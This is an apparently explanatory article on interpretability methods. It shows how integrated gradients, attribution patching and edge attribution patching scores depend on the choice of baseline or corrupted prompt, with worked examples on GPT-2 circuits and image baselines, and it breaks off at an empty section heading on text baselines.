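# How gradient-based attribution scores depend on the baseline or corrupted input

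## Gradients, integrated gradients and attribution patching

An attribution score represents how much one part of a neural network's computation contributed to a particular output. The part can be an input feature, such as a pixel of an image or a word of a prompt, or a component inside the network. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks produce their outputs, use these scores mostly to choose which parts to examine closely, since a large model has too many to examine them all.

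A contribution can only be defined relative to an alternative. Crediting the word "Mary" with a prediction implies that the prediction would have been different with something else in its place. The researcher must choose this alternative, called the reference. It may be a vector of zeros, an average, a blurred copy of an image, or the value that the same part takes when the network processes another prompt. A reference meant to represent missing information, like the zeros or the blur, is called a baseline.

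### Two runs of one model

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. A component's activation is the value it computes on a given prompt. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, the residual stream, from which all later components take their input. At the end, the model converts the residual stream into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means that the token is more likely to come next.

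*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the natural next word is "Mary". The methods below all require reducing the model's output to a single number, called the metric. The usual choice here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The subtraction removes anything that raises both logits equally, such as evidence that the next word should be a name. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56, and the model ranked the correct name above the other 99.3% of the time.

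The clean run is the model's computation on this prompt, and the corrupted run is its computation on an altered prompt. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, swaps the name in the second clause, so the sentence ends "Mary gave a drink to" and the right answer becomes "John". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, replace that name with a third one, such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely.

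### Activation patching

The direct way to measure a component's contribution is to change it and see what happens. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores the component's activation. The researcher then runs the model on the clean prompt, overwrites that one activation with the stored value, lets all later layers recompute, and reads off the metric. Writing $a$ for the activation and $M$ for the metric,

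$$\text{effect} = M(\text{clean run}) - M(\text{clean run with } a \text{ set to } a^{\text{ref}})$$

All formulas below subtract the reference value from the clean value, so a positive score means the component's clean value raises the metric. For example, if the clean metric is 3.5 and patching one head lowers it to 2.0, that head's effect is 1.5. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) subtract in the opposite order, which gives the same head a score of −1.5. Many papers then rank components by absolute value, so the sign doesn't affect the ranking.

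We can also do the reverse and insert a clean activation into the corrupted run. Nanda prefers this version because it tests whether one activation is enough to restore the right answer, which is stronger evidence than seeing the answer get worse when that activation is removed. Kramár and colleagues use the first version but consider both valid.

Activation patching needs one forward pass (one run of the model) per component, and the number of components depends on how finely the researcher divides the model. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP blocks in the models they studied, but between 229,376 and 350,208 MLP neurons. Kramár and colleagues counted 2.7 billion components in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each token position as a separate component. Running the model that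 many times to explain one prompt is impractical. The scores that need less compute all replace these runs with gradients.

### From the plain gradient to integrated gradients

The gradient of the metric with respect to a feature $x_i$ is the rate at which the metric changes as $x_i$ moves slightly:

$$\text{plain gradient}_i = \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}$$

One forward pass and one backward pass (also used to compute gradients in training) give this number for every feature at once. The plain gradient is the slope at the clean input. It uses no reference, so it does not measure how far the feature is from any other value.

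Gradient times input multiplies the slope by the feature's own value, at the same cost:

$$\text{gradient times input}_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial M}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradient × input comes from linear models, where people routinely inspect each coefficient multiplied by its feature. In a linear model, that product is exactly how much the output drops when the feature is set to zero. The score therefore has an implicit baseline of zero, since $x_i$ is short for $x_i - 0$.

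The plain gradient and gradient times input both fail where the network's output has flattened out. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays at 1 after that. At $x=2$ the slope is zero, so both scores are zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

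Their remedy, integrated gradients (IG), averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference input $x'$ to the actual input $x$ and multiplies by the displacement, the actual value minus the reference value:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with reference 0, the slope is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The average slope is one half and the displacement is 2, so the score is 1, which equals the change in the output. The paper uses a black image as the reference for images and, for text, a zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any actual word.

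IG has a property called completeness. The scores of all features add up to the difference in the metric between the input and the reference:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = M(x) - M(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) points out that it holds for any reference. It therefore doesn't help in choosing one. It also fixes only the sum of the attributions, not how that sum is divided among the features. For the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with reference $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, IG gives the entire change of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two along the whole line. The Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which features can be switched from reference to actual value, gives each feature one half. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede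 that preferring one of them seems somewhat subjective.

In practice, an average over $m$ points on the line approximates the integral, and each point takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the true total, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network. Completeness provides a check on $m$, which is too small if the scores do not add up to the difference in the metric.

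### Attribution patching and its edge versions

Attribution patching, which Nanda introduced, carries the same idea inside the network. Treat the metric as a function of one activation, with everything upstream left as it was in the clean run. For a small change this function is nearly a straight line, so

$$M(a^{\text{ref}}) \approx M(a^{\text{clean}}) + (a^{\text{ref}} - a^{\text{clean}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

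and rearranging gives an estimate of the activation-patching effect:

$$\text{attribution patching} = (a^{\text{clean}} - a^{\text{ref}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

The reference is normally the component's activation in the corrupted run. Two forward passes give the clean and corrupted activations of every component, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Nanda estimates that patching each of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, while attribution patching takes about as much computation as four, a speed-up of roughly 30,000 times. Attribution patching introduces some error wherever the metric curves between the clean and corrupted activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) and *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) both try to correct this error.

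Papers differ in where they take the gradient. Nanda takes it at the corrupted run, which matches the experiment of inserting clean activations there. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, take it at the clean run, as do Kramár and colleagues and *Beyond Patching* (2026). The difference in activations is the same either way, but the gradients at the two runs generally differ, so two papers can report different attribution patching scores for the same head on the same pair of prompts.

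The choice also limits which metrics a researcher can use. KL divergence, a popular metric, measures how far the patched model's output probabilities are from those of the clean run. At the clean run it is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero, and so is every attribution score. Syed and colleagues avoided KL divergence for this reason.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores connections instead of components. Because the residual stream is a sum, the input of a component $v$ is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components $u$, and each pair $(u, v)$ counts as an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. With $z_u$ and $z'_u$ for the output of $u$ in the clean and corrupted runs, and the gradient taken with respect to the input of $v$ at the clean run,

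$$\text{EAP}(u,v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \nabla_v M$$

The gradient at $v$ is the same for every $u$ that feeds it, so the method still needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. The reference is the output of $u$ in the corrupted run.

Hanna and colleagues combined EAP with integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. Their EAP-IG keeps the displacement but averages the gradient over $m$ blends of the two prompts' embeddings, $e$ for the clean prompt and $e'$ for the corrupted one:

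$$\text{EAP-IG}(u,v) = (z_u - z'_u) \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v M\big(e' + \tfrac{k}{m}(e - e')\big)$$

They use $m = 5$, which makes the method about five times as expensive as EAP.

Completeness does not carry over because the path here runs through the input embeddings, while the displacement is that of an internal activation. Suppose an activation is $a = x^2$ and the metric is $a^2$, with $x$ going from 0 to 1. The metric changes by 1, but the displacement of $a$ is 1 and the average gradient along the path is two thirds, so the score, their product, is two thirds. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step. The resulting score, called conductance, is 1 in the example.

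Another variant interpolates the activations layer by layer. According to *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of this kind, this takes $m$ passes for each layer. Small differences in code also matter. With $m = 1$, the formula above uses only the clean prompt and reduces to EAP, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) notes that EAP and one-step EAP-IG differ in the benchmark's implementations.

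| Score | Reference | Point of the gradient | Passes per prompt, all parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Usually the corrupted activation | No gradient | One forward per part, plus the clean and corrupted runs |
| Plain gradient | None | Clean input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | Zero (hidden) | Clean input | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline input | $m$ points between baseline and input | $m$ forward, $m$ backward |
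| Attribution patching | Usually the corrupted activation | Clean or corrupted run | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP | Corrupted output of the sending component | Clean run | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| EAP-IG | Corrupted output of the sending component | $m$ blends of the two prompts | About $m$ forward, $m$ backward |

### Circuits and the two standard tasks

Researchers usually keep the highest-scoring components or edges and call the result a circuit, the small part of the model that they take to carry out the task. Wang and colleagues built their circuit for the indirect-object sentences largely by hand, and it contained 26 attention heads. EAP automates the procedure. Syed and colleagues sort the edges by absolute score and keep the top $k$, while Hanna and colleagues add edges one at a time with a greedy search.

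Faithfulness measures how well a circuit stands in for the whole model. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, replaces every edge outside the circuit with its value from the corrupted run, and computes

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{M(\text{circuit}) - M(\text{corrupted})}{M(\text{clean}) - M(\text{corrupted})}$$

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's clean metric, and 0 means that it does no better than the corrupted run. With a clean metric of 3.5, a corrupted metric of 0 and a circuit that reaches 2.8, faithfulness is 0.8. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that hold 1–2% of the edges and recover at least 85% of performance. The test needs its own reference to supply values for the edges outside the circuit. Wang and colleagues also test circuits for "completeness", meaning that the circuit includes every component the model uses for the task.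 This is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

Researchers compare two circuits using the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical ones. Two circuits of 100 edges that share 50 score 50/150, or one third, even though each shares half its edges with the other. That is far above chance, because two random sets of 100 edges from GPT-2 small would on average share fewer than one. High overlap does not guarantee equal faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP and EAP-IG circuits both overlapped heavily with circuits from earlier causal experiments, but the EAP-IG circuits were more faithful on many tasks.

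Two tasks recur in these experiments. In indirect object identification (IOI), the model receives sentences like the one about Mary and John and should continue them with the name that appears only once. The metric is the difference between the two names' logits, and the corrupted prompt changes one or more of the names.

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) introduced the Greater-Than task, which uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model should complete this prompt with a number above 32. The metric is the total probability of the valid two-digit endings minus that of the invalid ones. The corrupted prompt changes the last two digits of the start year to "01", so almost any ending is valid.

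## How the reference point enters a score

Gradient times input, integrated gradients and attribution patching all multiply a displacement by a slope:

$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \times \text{slope}_i$$

Here $x_i$ and $x'_i$ are the clean and reference values of a feature or component. The reference always affects the score through the displacement between them. It can also affect the slope if the method takes gradients at the reference or along a path that starts there.

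The reference affects different parts of the score in different methods. If attribution patching uses the gradient at the clean run, a new reference changes only the displacement, so doubling the displacement doubles the score. If it uses the gradient at the corrupted run, the gradient changes too. In integrated gradients, a new reference changes the displacement and every point on the path except the clean end. In EAP-IG, the same corrupted prompt determines both the displacement of each component's output and the starting point of the path through the embeddings.

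### Features that equal their reference

A feature with the same value in the input and the reference has a displacement of zero, so its score is zero whatever the slope. Activation patching also gives zero, because overwriting an activation with an identical value changes nothing. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk partly from blood sugar. If a patient's blood sugar is zero, which would be fatal, and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk. A black pixel likewise gets no credit when the baseline is a black image.

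A corrupted prompt can produce zero scores across whole stretches of a sentence. In GPT-2, an activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the corrupted prompt changes only the name in the second clause of the sentence about Mary and John, all activations at earlier tokens stay the same and score zero. These include the activations at the first "Mary", even though the model needs that token to produce the right name. Nanda adds that the name swap can't show how the model determines that a name should come next, because a name should come next in both prompts. To find components that track the order of the names, Nanda suggests a corrupted prompt that reverses the two names in the first clause.

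A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline gets a score of zero. This is correct for the comparison that the researcher chose, but the model may still use the feature. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* (2024) says that the score does not reflect information that the baseline and the input share. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a baseline has to be a possible input, so a feature's real value can be the same as the value used to mark it as missing.

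A score can be zero even when the displacement is not. The output of an attention head is a vector, and its score is the dot product of the displacement and the gradient. If the displacement is $(1, -1)$ and the gradient is $(2, 2)$, the two terms cancel.

### A linear model

Take $f(a, b) = 3a + 2b$ at the clean point $(2, 4)$, where $f = 14$. The slope is 3 for $a$ and 2 for $b$ everywhere. With the reference $(0, 0)$, the scores are

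$$a: (2 - 0) \times 3 = 6 \qquad b: (4 - 0) \times 2 = 8$$

and with the reference $(0, 3)$ they are

$$a: (2 - 0) \times 3 = 6 \qquad b: (4 - 3) \times 2 = 2$$

The first reference ranks $b$ higher and the second ranks $a$ higher.

Every displacement-based method gives these numbers. Attribution patching gives them whether the slope is taken at the input or at the baseline, because the slope is the same at both, and integrated gradients averages that same constant slope. Activation patching also gives the same numbers. Setting $a$ to 0 lowers $f$ from 14 to 8, an effect of 6. Setting $b$ to 0 lowers $f$ to 6, an effect of 8, while setting $b$ to 3 lowers it only to 12, an effect of 2. Ancona and colleagues proved that, with a zero baseline, gradient times input, integrated gradients and setting one feature at a time to zero give identical attributions on any linear model. *Axiomatic Attribution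 for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) studies how to divide a change in a quantity among the variables that produced it, and also takes slope times displacement as the natural rule for linear functions.

So the ranking reverses without any approximation error. Both times, the scores sum to the rise in $f$, which is 14 from the first reference and 8 from the second. In the second comparison $b$ starts at 3, so $f$ already includes most of what $b$ adds. If $a$ keeps its reference of 0, $a$ has the larger score in absolute value whenever the reference for $b$ lies between 1 and 7. The agreement between the methods doesn't help in choosing whether to use a reference inside that range.

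### A product

In a product, the effect of one feature depends on the value of the other, so the reference can also change the slope. For example, $f(a, b) = ab$ equals 2 at the clean point $(2, 1)$. The slope for $a$ there is $b = 1$, and the slope for $b$ is $a = 2$.

With the reference $(1, 1)$, only $a$ differs from the original input. Setting $a$ to 1 lowers $f$ from 2 to 1, so its activation-patching effect is 1. Attribution patching multiplies the displacement of 1 by the slope of 1, which also gives 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 as well, because $b$ stays at 1 on the straight line between the two points, so the average slope for $a$ is 1. Since $b$ is the same in both inputs, its score is 0 under all three methods.

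With the reference $(2, -1)$, only $b$ differs from the clean point. Setting $b$ to $-1$ lowers $f$ from 2 to $-2$, an effect of 4. The displacement is 2 and the slope for $b$ is 2 along the whole line, so attribution patching and integrated gradients also give $2 \times 2 = 4$. Since $a$ now scores zero, changing only the reference has moved all the credit from $a$ to $b$.

With the reference $(0, 0)$, both features differ, with displacements of 2 and 1, and the methods split. With the gradient at the clean point, attribution patching gives

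$$a: 2 \times 1 = 2 \qquad b: 1 \times 2 = 2$$

For integrated gradients, the points on the line are $(2\alpha, \alpha)$ with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The average slope is one half for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so

$$a: 2 \times \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = 1 \qquad b: 1 \times \int_0^1 2\alpha \, d\alpha = 1$$

At the reference both slopes are zero, so attribution patching with the gradient there gives 0 and 0.

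| Scores for $a$ and $b$ in $f = ab$ at $(2, 1)$ | Reference $(1, 1)$ | Reference $(2, -1)$ | Reference $(0, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one part of the clean run | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Attribution patching, clean gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 2, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 1, 1 |
| Attribution patching, reference gradient | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Restore one part of the corrupted run | 1, 0 | 0, 4 | 0, 0 |
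| Plain gradient at the clean point | 1, 2 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |

Two of the three answers in the last column, 2 and 0, are exact activation-patching effects, so neither is an error. Replacing $a$ with 0 in the clean run lowers $f$ from 2 to 0, an effect of 2. Restoring $a$ to 2 in the corrupted run leaves $f$ at 0, because $b$ is still 0. The score from the gradient at the clean point matches the replacement experiment, and the score from the gradient at the reference matches the restoration experiment. Both matches are exact because $ab$ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed. In a real network, curvature makes them approximate.

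Kramár and colleagues loosely describe replacement as a test of whether an activation is necessary, and restoration as a test of whether it is sufficient. In the product, each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. The opposite is true of $a + b - ab$, with both features going from 0 to 1. Either feature alone brings the function to 1, so replacing one has no effect and restoring one has an effect of 1. The gradient for $a$ is $1 - b$, which is 0 at the clean point and 1 at the reference, while integrated gradients gives one half to each feature. Language models contain such structures. In the GPT-2 circuit for indirect objects, when a researcher removes the attention heads that normally perform the task, some "backup" heads take over part of it, which makes the removed heads look less important in a replacement experiment.

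How much the direction matters depends on the corrupted prompt. *How to think about activation patching* points out that swapping the two names leaves the clean and corrupted runs nearly symmetric, because the model performs the same task on both with different names. If the second clause contains a third name instead, the model doesn't need to perform the task on the corrupted prompt.

### Where to measure the slope

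With more than two factors the gap between the two ends can be large. Sun and Sundararajan describe a firm that imports a good. Its spending is the quantity, times the foreign price, times the exchange rate. The quantity goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90, a change of 86. They calculate the scores with slopes at the final values. Repeating the calculation with other slopes gives the remaining rows:

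| Slope measured at | Quantity | Price | Exchange rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final values | 18 | 82.5 | 30 | 130.5 |
| Starting values | 1 | 44 | 2 | 47 |
| Average of the two ends | 9.5 | 63.25 | 16 | 88.75 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 8.6 | 62.3 | 15.1 | 86 |

Sun and Sundararajan reject the slopes at the final values because the scores add up to far more than the actual change. That is a good objection if the goal is to divide 86 among three causes. But the same scores are exact if they are read as replacement effects. Returning the price alone to 1 would cut spending from 90 to 7.5, a drop of 82.5. Part of the increase needed two or three factors to rise together, and the effect of each factor involved includes that part in full. The effects therefore add up to more than 86.

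Averaging the gradients at the two ends comes close to integrated gradients here, and the two are identical for a product of two factors. Hanna and colleagues tried this average as a substitute for EAP-IG that takes less compute, using one gradient from the clean run and one from the corrupted run. Across six tasks on GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than the average on only one, subject-verb agreement. In these tasks, most of the benefit of a path came from including a gradient away from the clean run.

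### The path between two fixed ends

The path can change a score even when its endpoints are fixed. For $f = ab$, one path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$ raises $a$ to 2 and then raises $b$ to 1. While $a$ rises, $b$ is 0, so $f$ does not change and $a$ gets a score of 0. All of the change in $f$ happens while $b$ rises, so $b$ gets a score of 2. Raising $b$ first reverses the two scores, and the straight line gives each variable a score of 1. All three paths satisfy completeness, since the scores sum to 2, the total change in $f$.

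Even a feature with zero displacement can get a nonzero score, depending on the path. Suppose the function is $ab$, and $a$ is 1 at both ends while $b$ goes from 0 to 1. A path could raise $a$ to 3, then raise $b$ to 1, and then lower $a$ back to 1. On this path $b$ scores 3 and $a$ scores $-2$, despite its zero displacement. Sun and Sundararajan exclude such paths by requiring each variable to move in only one direction, so a variable with equal end values stays constant. The straight line meets this requirement.

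There are also arguments for the straight line over other one-directional paths. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable features when they have equal values in the reference and equal values in the input. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives integrated gradients from the same symmetry condition and a requirement that scores not depend on units. These results justify the choice of path but take the reference as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists the reference and the path as separate choices and recommends that studies report both.

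Inside a network, researchers must also choose which values to interpolate. Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG, which blends the input embeddings, with two alternatives on the same six tasks. Blending activations layer by layer gave roughly equally faithful circuits but took more computation. Blending the activations of all components at once gave less faithful circuits on every task except indirect object identification. All three versions used the same clean and corrupted prompts, so these differences came from the interpolation path.

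### What a new reference leaves unchanged

The plain gradient at the clean input is the same for every reference, since its formula doesn't contain one. Its components are 3 and 2 in the linear example and 1 and 2 in the product example. In a linear model, the gradient is also the same at every input.

A feature that the model ignores also keeps its score when the reference changes. Its slope is zero everywhere, so it scores zero against any fixed reference. A second reference can therefore help explain a zero score. A feature that scored zero only because it matched the first reference may get a nonzero score with a different reference value, but an ignored feature will still score zero.

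That guarantee requires replacing features with fixed values, or with values drawn independently of the input. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a method that instead averages the model's output over data points that resemble the input in the features it holds fixed. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the trained model ignored seven of the ten features. The averaging method still gave those seven features nonzero scores, because features are related in the data. With a single baseline, all seven scored zero.

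The plain gradient avoids the choice of reference, but it measures how the output responds to a small change in an input, not how much the input contributed relative to a reference. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor whose capital in ten years will be $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts in two investments. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second. Suppose the investor has put \$100,000 into the first and \$1,000 into the second. Compared with investing nothing, the first contributes \$105,000 of the final capital and the second only \$10,000. Compared with an earlier portfolio of \$99,000 and \$0, the contributions are \$1,050 and \$10,000. The slopes are the same in both comparisons because they don't depend on the amounts invested.

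The plain gradient also depends on the units of each feature. Suppose a model's output rises by 9 for each degree Celsius, which is the same as 5 for each degree Fahrenheit, and rises by 7 for each unit of some other feature. The plain gradient ranks temperature first in Celsius and second in Fahrenheit, although the two models make identical predictions. Displacement corrects for this. If the clean temperature is 30 °C (86 °F) and the reference is 20 °C (68 °F), the score is

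$$10 \times 9 = 90 \quad \text{in Celsius} \qquad 18 \times 5 = 90 \quad \text{in Fahrenheit}$$

Sundararajan and Najmi call this property affine scale invariance and argue that a feature's score should not depend on its units or zero point. The researcher has to convert the reference along with the input. Gradient times input lacks this property because it implicitly uses zero as the reference, and zero is a different temperature on each scale. In the example, it gives 270 in Celsius and 430 in Fahrenheit.

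Internal activations have no natural units. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation and halves the gradient with respect to that activation, but leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Rescaling can therefore change a ranking of neurons by plain gradient without changing the model's behaviour. The product of displacement and gradient stays the same, as long as the reference activation comes from running the rescaled network.

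The plain gradient vanishes where the output has flattened out, as in the ReLU example that Sundararajan and colleagues use to motivate integrated gradients. Attention weights in a language model flatten out in a similar way. A softmax function turns a head's raw scores into weights between 0 and 1, and the slope of a weight $p$ with respect to its own raw score is $p(1-p)$. The slope is 0.25 at a weight of 0.5 but only about 0.01 at a weight of 0.99. Replacing a key or query (the vectors from which a head computes its raw scores) could therefore shift most of the attention elsewhere even though the gradient at the clean run is close to zero. Kramár and colleagues found many such keys and queries in Pythia-12B, a 12-billion-parameter language model, where attribution patching ranked them low despite their large patching effects.

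For keys and queries, Kramár and colleagues recompute the attention weights with the corrupted key or query and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Like integrated gradients, this fix needs values from outside the clean run, so it again requires choosing a reference.

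## Zero, mean, blurred and noise baselines at the input

Integrated gradients comes from cooperative game theory, where a player can join a group or stay out of it. A pixel can't be left out in the same way because a classifier needs a number in every position, so the researcher has to pick a number to represent a missing pixel. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, by Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, compares several ways of choosing that number on the image classifier Inception V4. Every option gives some features low scores whether or not the classifier relies on them.

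### Zeros and averages

Using a vector of zeros as the baseline assumes that zero means a feature is absent. In the blood-sugar example, a fatal reading of zero gets no attribution because it equals the baseline. The scores of healthy patients are distorted too, because comparing their normal blood sugar with a fatal level can give it a large attribution for a low predicted risk.

In images, a black baseline favours bright pixels. When Sturmfels and colleagues applied it to a photo of a killer whale, the attributions did not highlight the black parts of the animal. A baseline of any other single colour hides that colour instead. Many image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training images, so a vector of zeros represents that average rather than black.

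Outside images, zero may not resemble missing information. *Constructing sensible baselines for Integrated Gradients* studies a network that distinguishes signs of a hypothetical heavy quark from ordinary particle collisions, using measurements such as momenta and angles. An angle can run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so zero is a specific direction. Some other features can never be zero, and a vector of zeros generally does not describe a physical event.

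The obvious alternative is the dataset mean, which treats a typical value as uninformative. Features close to their average therefore get little attribution, and unusual ones get more. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) uses this baseline on Lorenz-63, a system of three equations whose state circles around two lobes. All three variables get little importance near the centre of the system's range, where displacements from the mean are small. The paper also warns that a mean state may never occur in reality. For instance, a yes/no feature might average 0.3, a value that no single case can have. It still counts an explicit baseline as a possible advantage, because choosing one makes clear which question the researcher is asking.

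### Blur, noise and the most distant image

A blurred baseline keeps the image's large shapes and removes the detail. Each pixel's displacement is its difference from a weighted average of its neighbours, so edges and fine textures get most of the attribution. The inside of a large plain object gets very little, whatever its colour.

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, also change the path. Their method, Blur IG, starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually reduces the blur, instead of fading between the blurred and sharp versions. They argue that a Gaussian blur can only destroy edges and textures, while fading in from another image can create new ones. For a container that the network identified as eggnog, Blur IG highlighted the label, while ordinary IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top of the container. The network classified similar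 containers without the label as water jugs, which supports the Blur IG result. Their claim that Blur IG eliminates the baseline seems too strong, because the path still starts at the most blurred image and the researcher still chooses the maximum blur.

A noise baseline gives each pixel a random value. With uniform noise, every valid brightness is equally likely, so the baseline doesn't systematically hide any colour. In a single draw, however, some random values fall close to the real ones, and those pixels get low scores. Noise also introduces edges. In a photo of a starfish, Xu and colleagues found that a noise baseline produced attributions outside the starfish. Averaging over several draws reduces such artefacts, but they consider this a heuristic fix that requires extra computation.

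The Gaussian baseline that Sturmfels and colleagues tested adds noise to the original image, so the difference between the image and the baseline is pure noise and doesn't depend on the pixel's colour. If the noise is weak, the object is still recognisable in the baseline and very little information is missing. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026) instead draws noise with the mean and variance of the training recordings. This keeps the general statistics of a brain signal but destroys its pattern over time, while a baseline of zeros removes the signal altogether. Attributions computed with the noise baseline therefore mainly reflect timing, while those computed with the zero baseline also reflect the strength of the signal.

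The most distant image avoids small displacements by setting each pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is further away. On a scale from 0 to 1, every displacement is at least 0.5 in size, but black and white pixels still get displacements twice as large as mid-grey ones. The displacement also changes sign at mid-grey. A pixel at 0.49 moves to 1 and one at 0.51 moves to 0, so these nearly identical greys have displacements of −0.51 and 0.51. If their slopes are similar, their scores have opposite signs. Sturmfels and colleagues object that this baseline doesn't represent missing information, because it contains a lot of information about the original image.

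### Averaging over many baselines

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$ and averages the IG scores over it:

$$\text{EG}_i = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial M\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

In practice, each sample uses one baseline from $D$ and one random point on the line from that baseline to the input. The scores add up to the metric at the input minus its average over the baselines. $D$ is usually the training data, so the scores are meant to show what distinguishes this input from the inputs the model was trained on.

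Averaging scores over many baselines differs from using the average input as a single baseline. Suppose the metric is $x^2$, the input is 0, and the training values are −1 and 1, equally often. The average value is 0, so the mean baseline gives a score of 0. Expected gradients gives −1, because the metric is 0 at the input and 1 at both training values. But in a linear model the two methods always agree, and a feature at its average value scores zero under both. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier method that averages the attributions from a black and a white baseline image. In a linear model, this is the same as using one mid-grey baseline.

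The researcher still has to choose the distribution. The particle-physics study used 200 ordinary collisions as baselines, about 20 from each of ten background processes, and averaged the scores of 5,000 signal events. It compared weighting the processes equally with weighting them by how often they occur. The masses of reconstructed jets (sprays of particles) do little to separate signal from background, but they ranked high with equal weights and much lower with realistic ones.

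To compare the baselines, the researchers retrained the network on only the $k$ highest-ranked features. Both averaged baselines gave better accuracy than zeros until $k$ reached about 15. This is decent evidence that the features ranked highest with the averaged baselines were more useful, at least for this task. However, Sturmfels and colleagues found that expected gradients, which samples its baselines, converges more slowly than IG with the same number of samples.

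### Baselines with a neutral output

Some researchers define missing information by the model's output. Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, require the baseline to lie on the decision boundary, where the network has no preference between classes. Their algorithm samples points on the boundary and selects one for each input. *FRInGe* (2026) cites a related proposal, in which "no information" means maximum entropy, with the model's probability spread evenly over all classes.

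An image with strong evidence for both a cat and a dog could leave a classifier undecided, so a neutral output does not guarantee an empty input. Different points on the decision boundary can also give different attributions, so Morasso and colleagues need a further criterion to choose among them.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025), which deals with medical data, describes an ideal baseline called the "perfect counterfactual". It has a neutral prediction and differs from the input only in the features that cause the model's prediction. The paper proves that IG then gives all the credit to those features, because every other feature has the same value in the baseline and the input. But to build such a baseline, one must already know the causal features, or have a generator that finds them, before computing any scores.

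### Baselines for text

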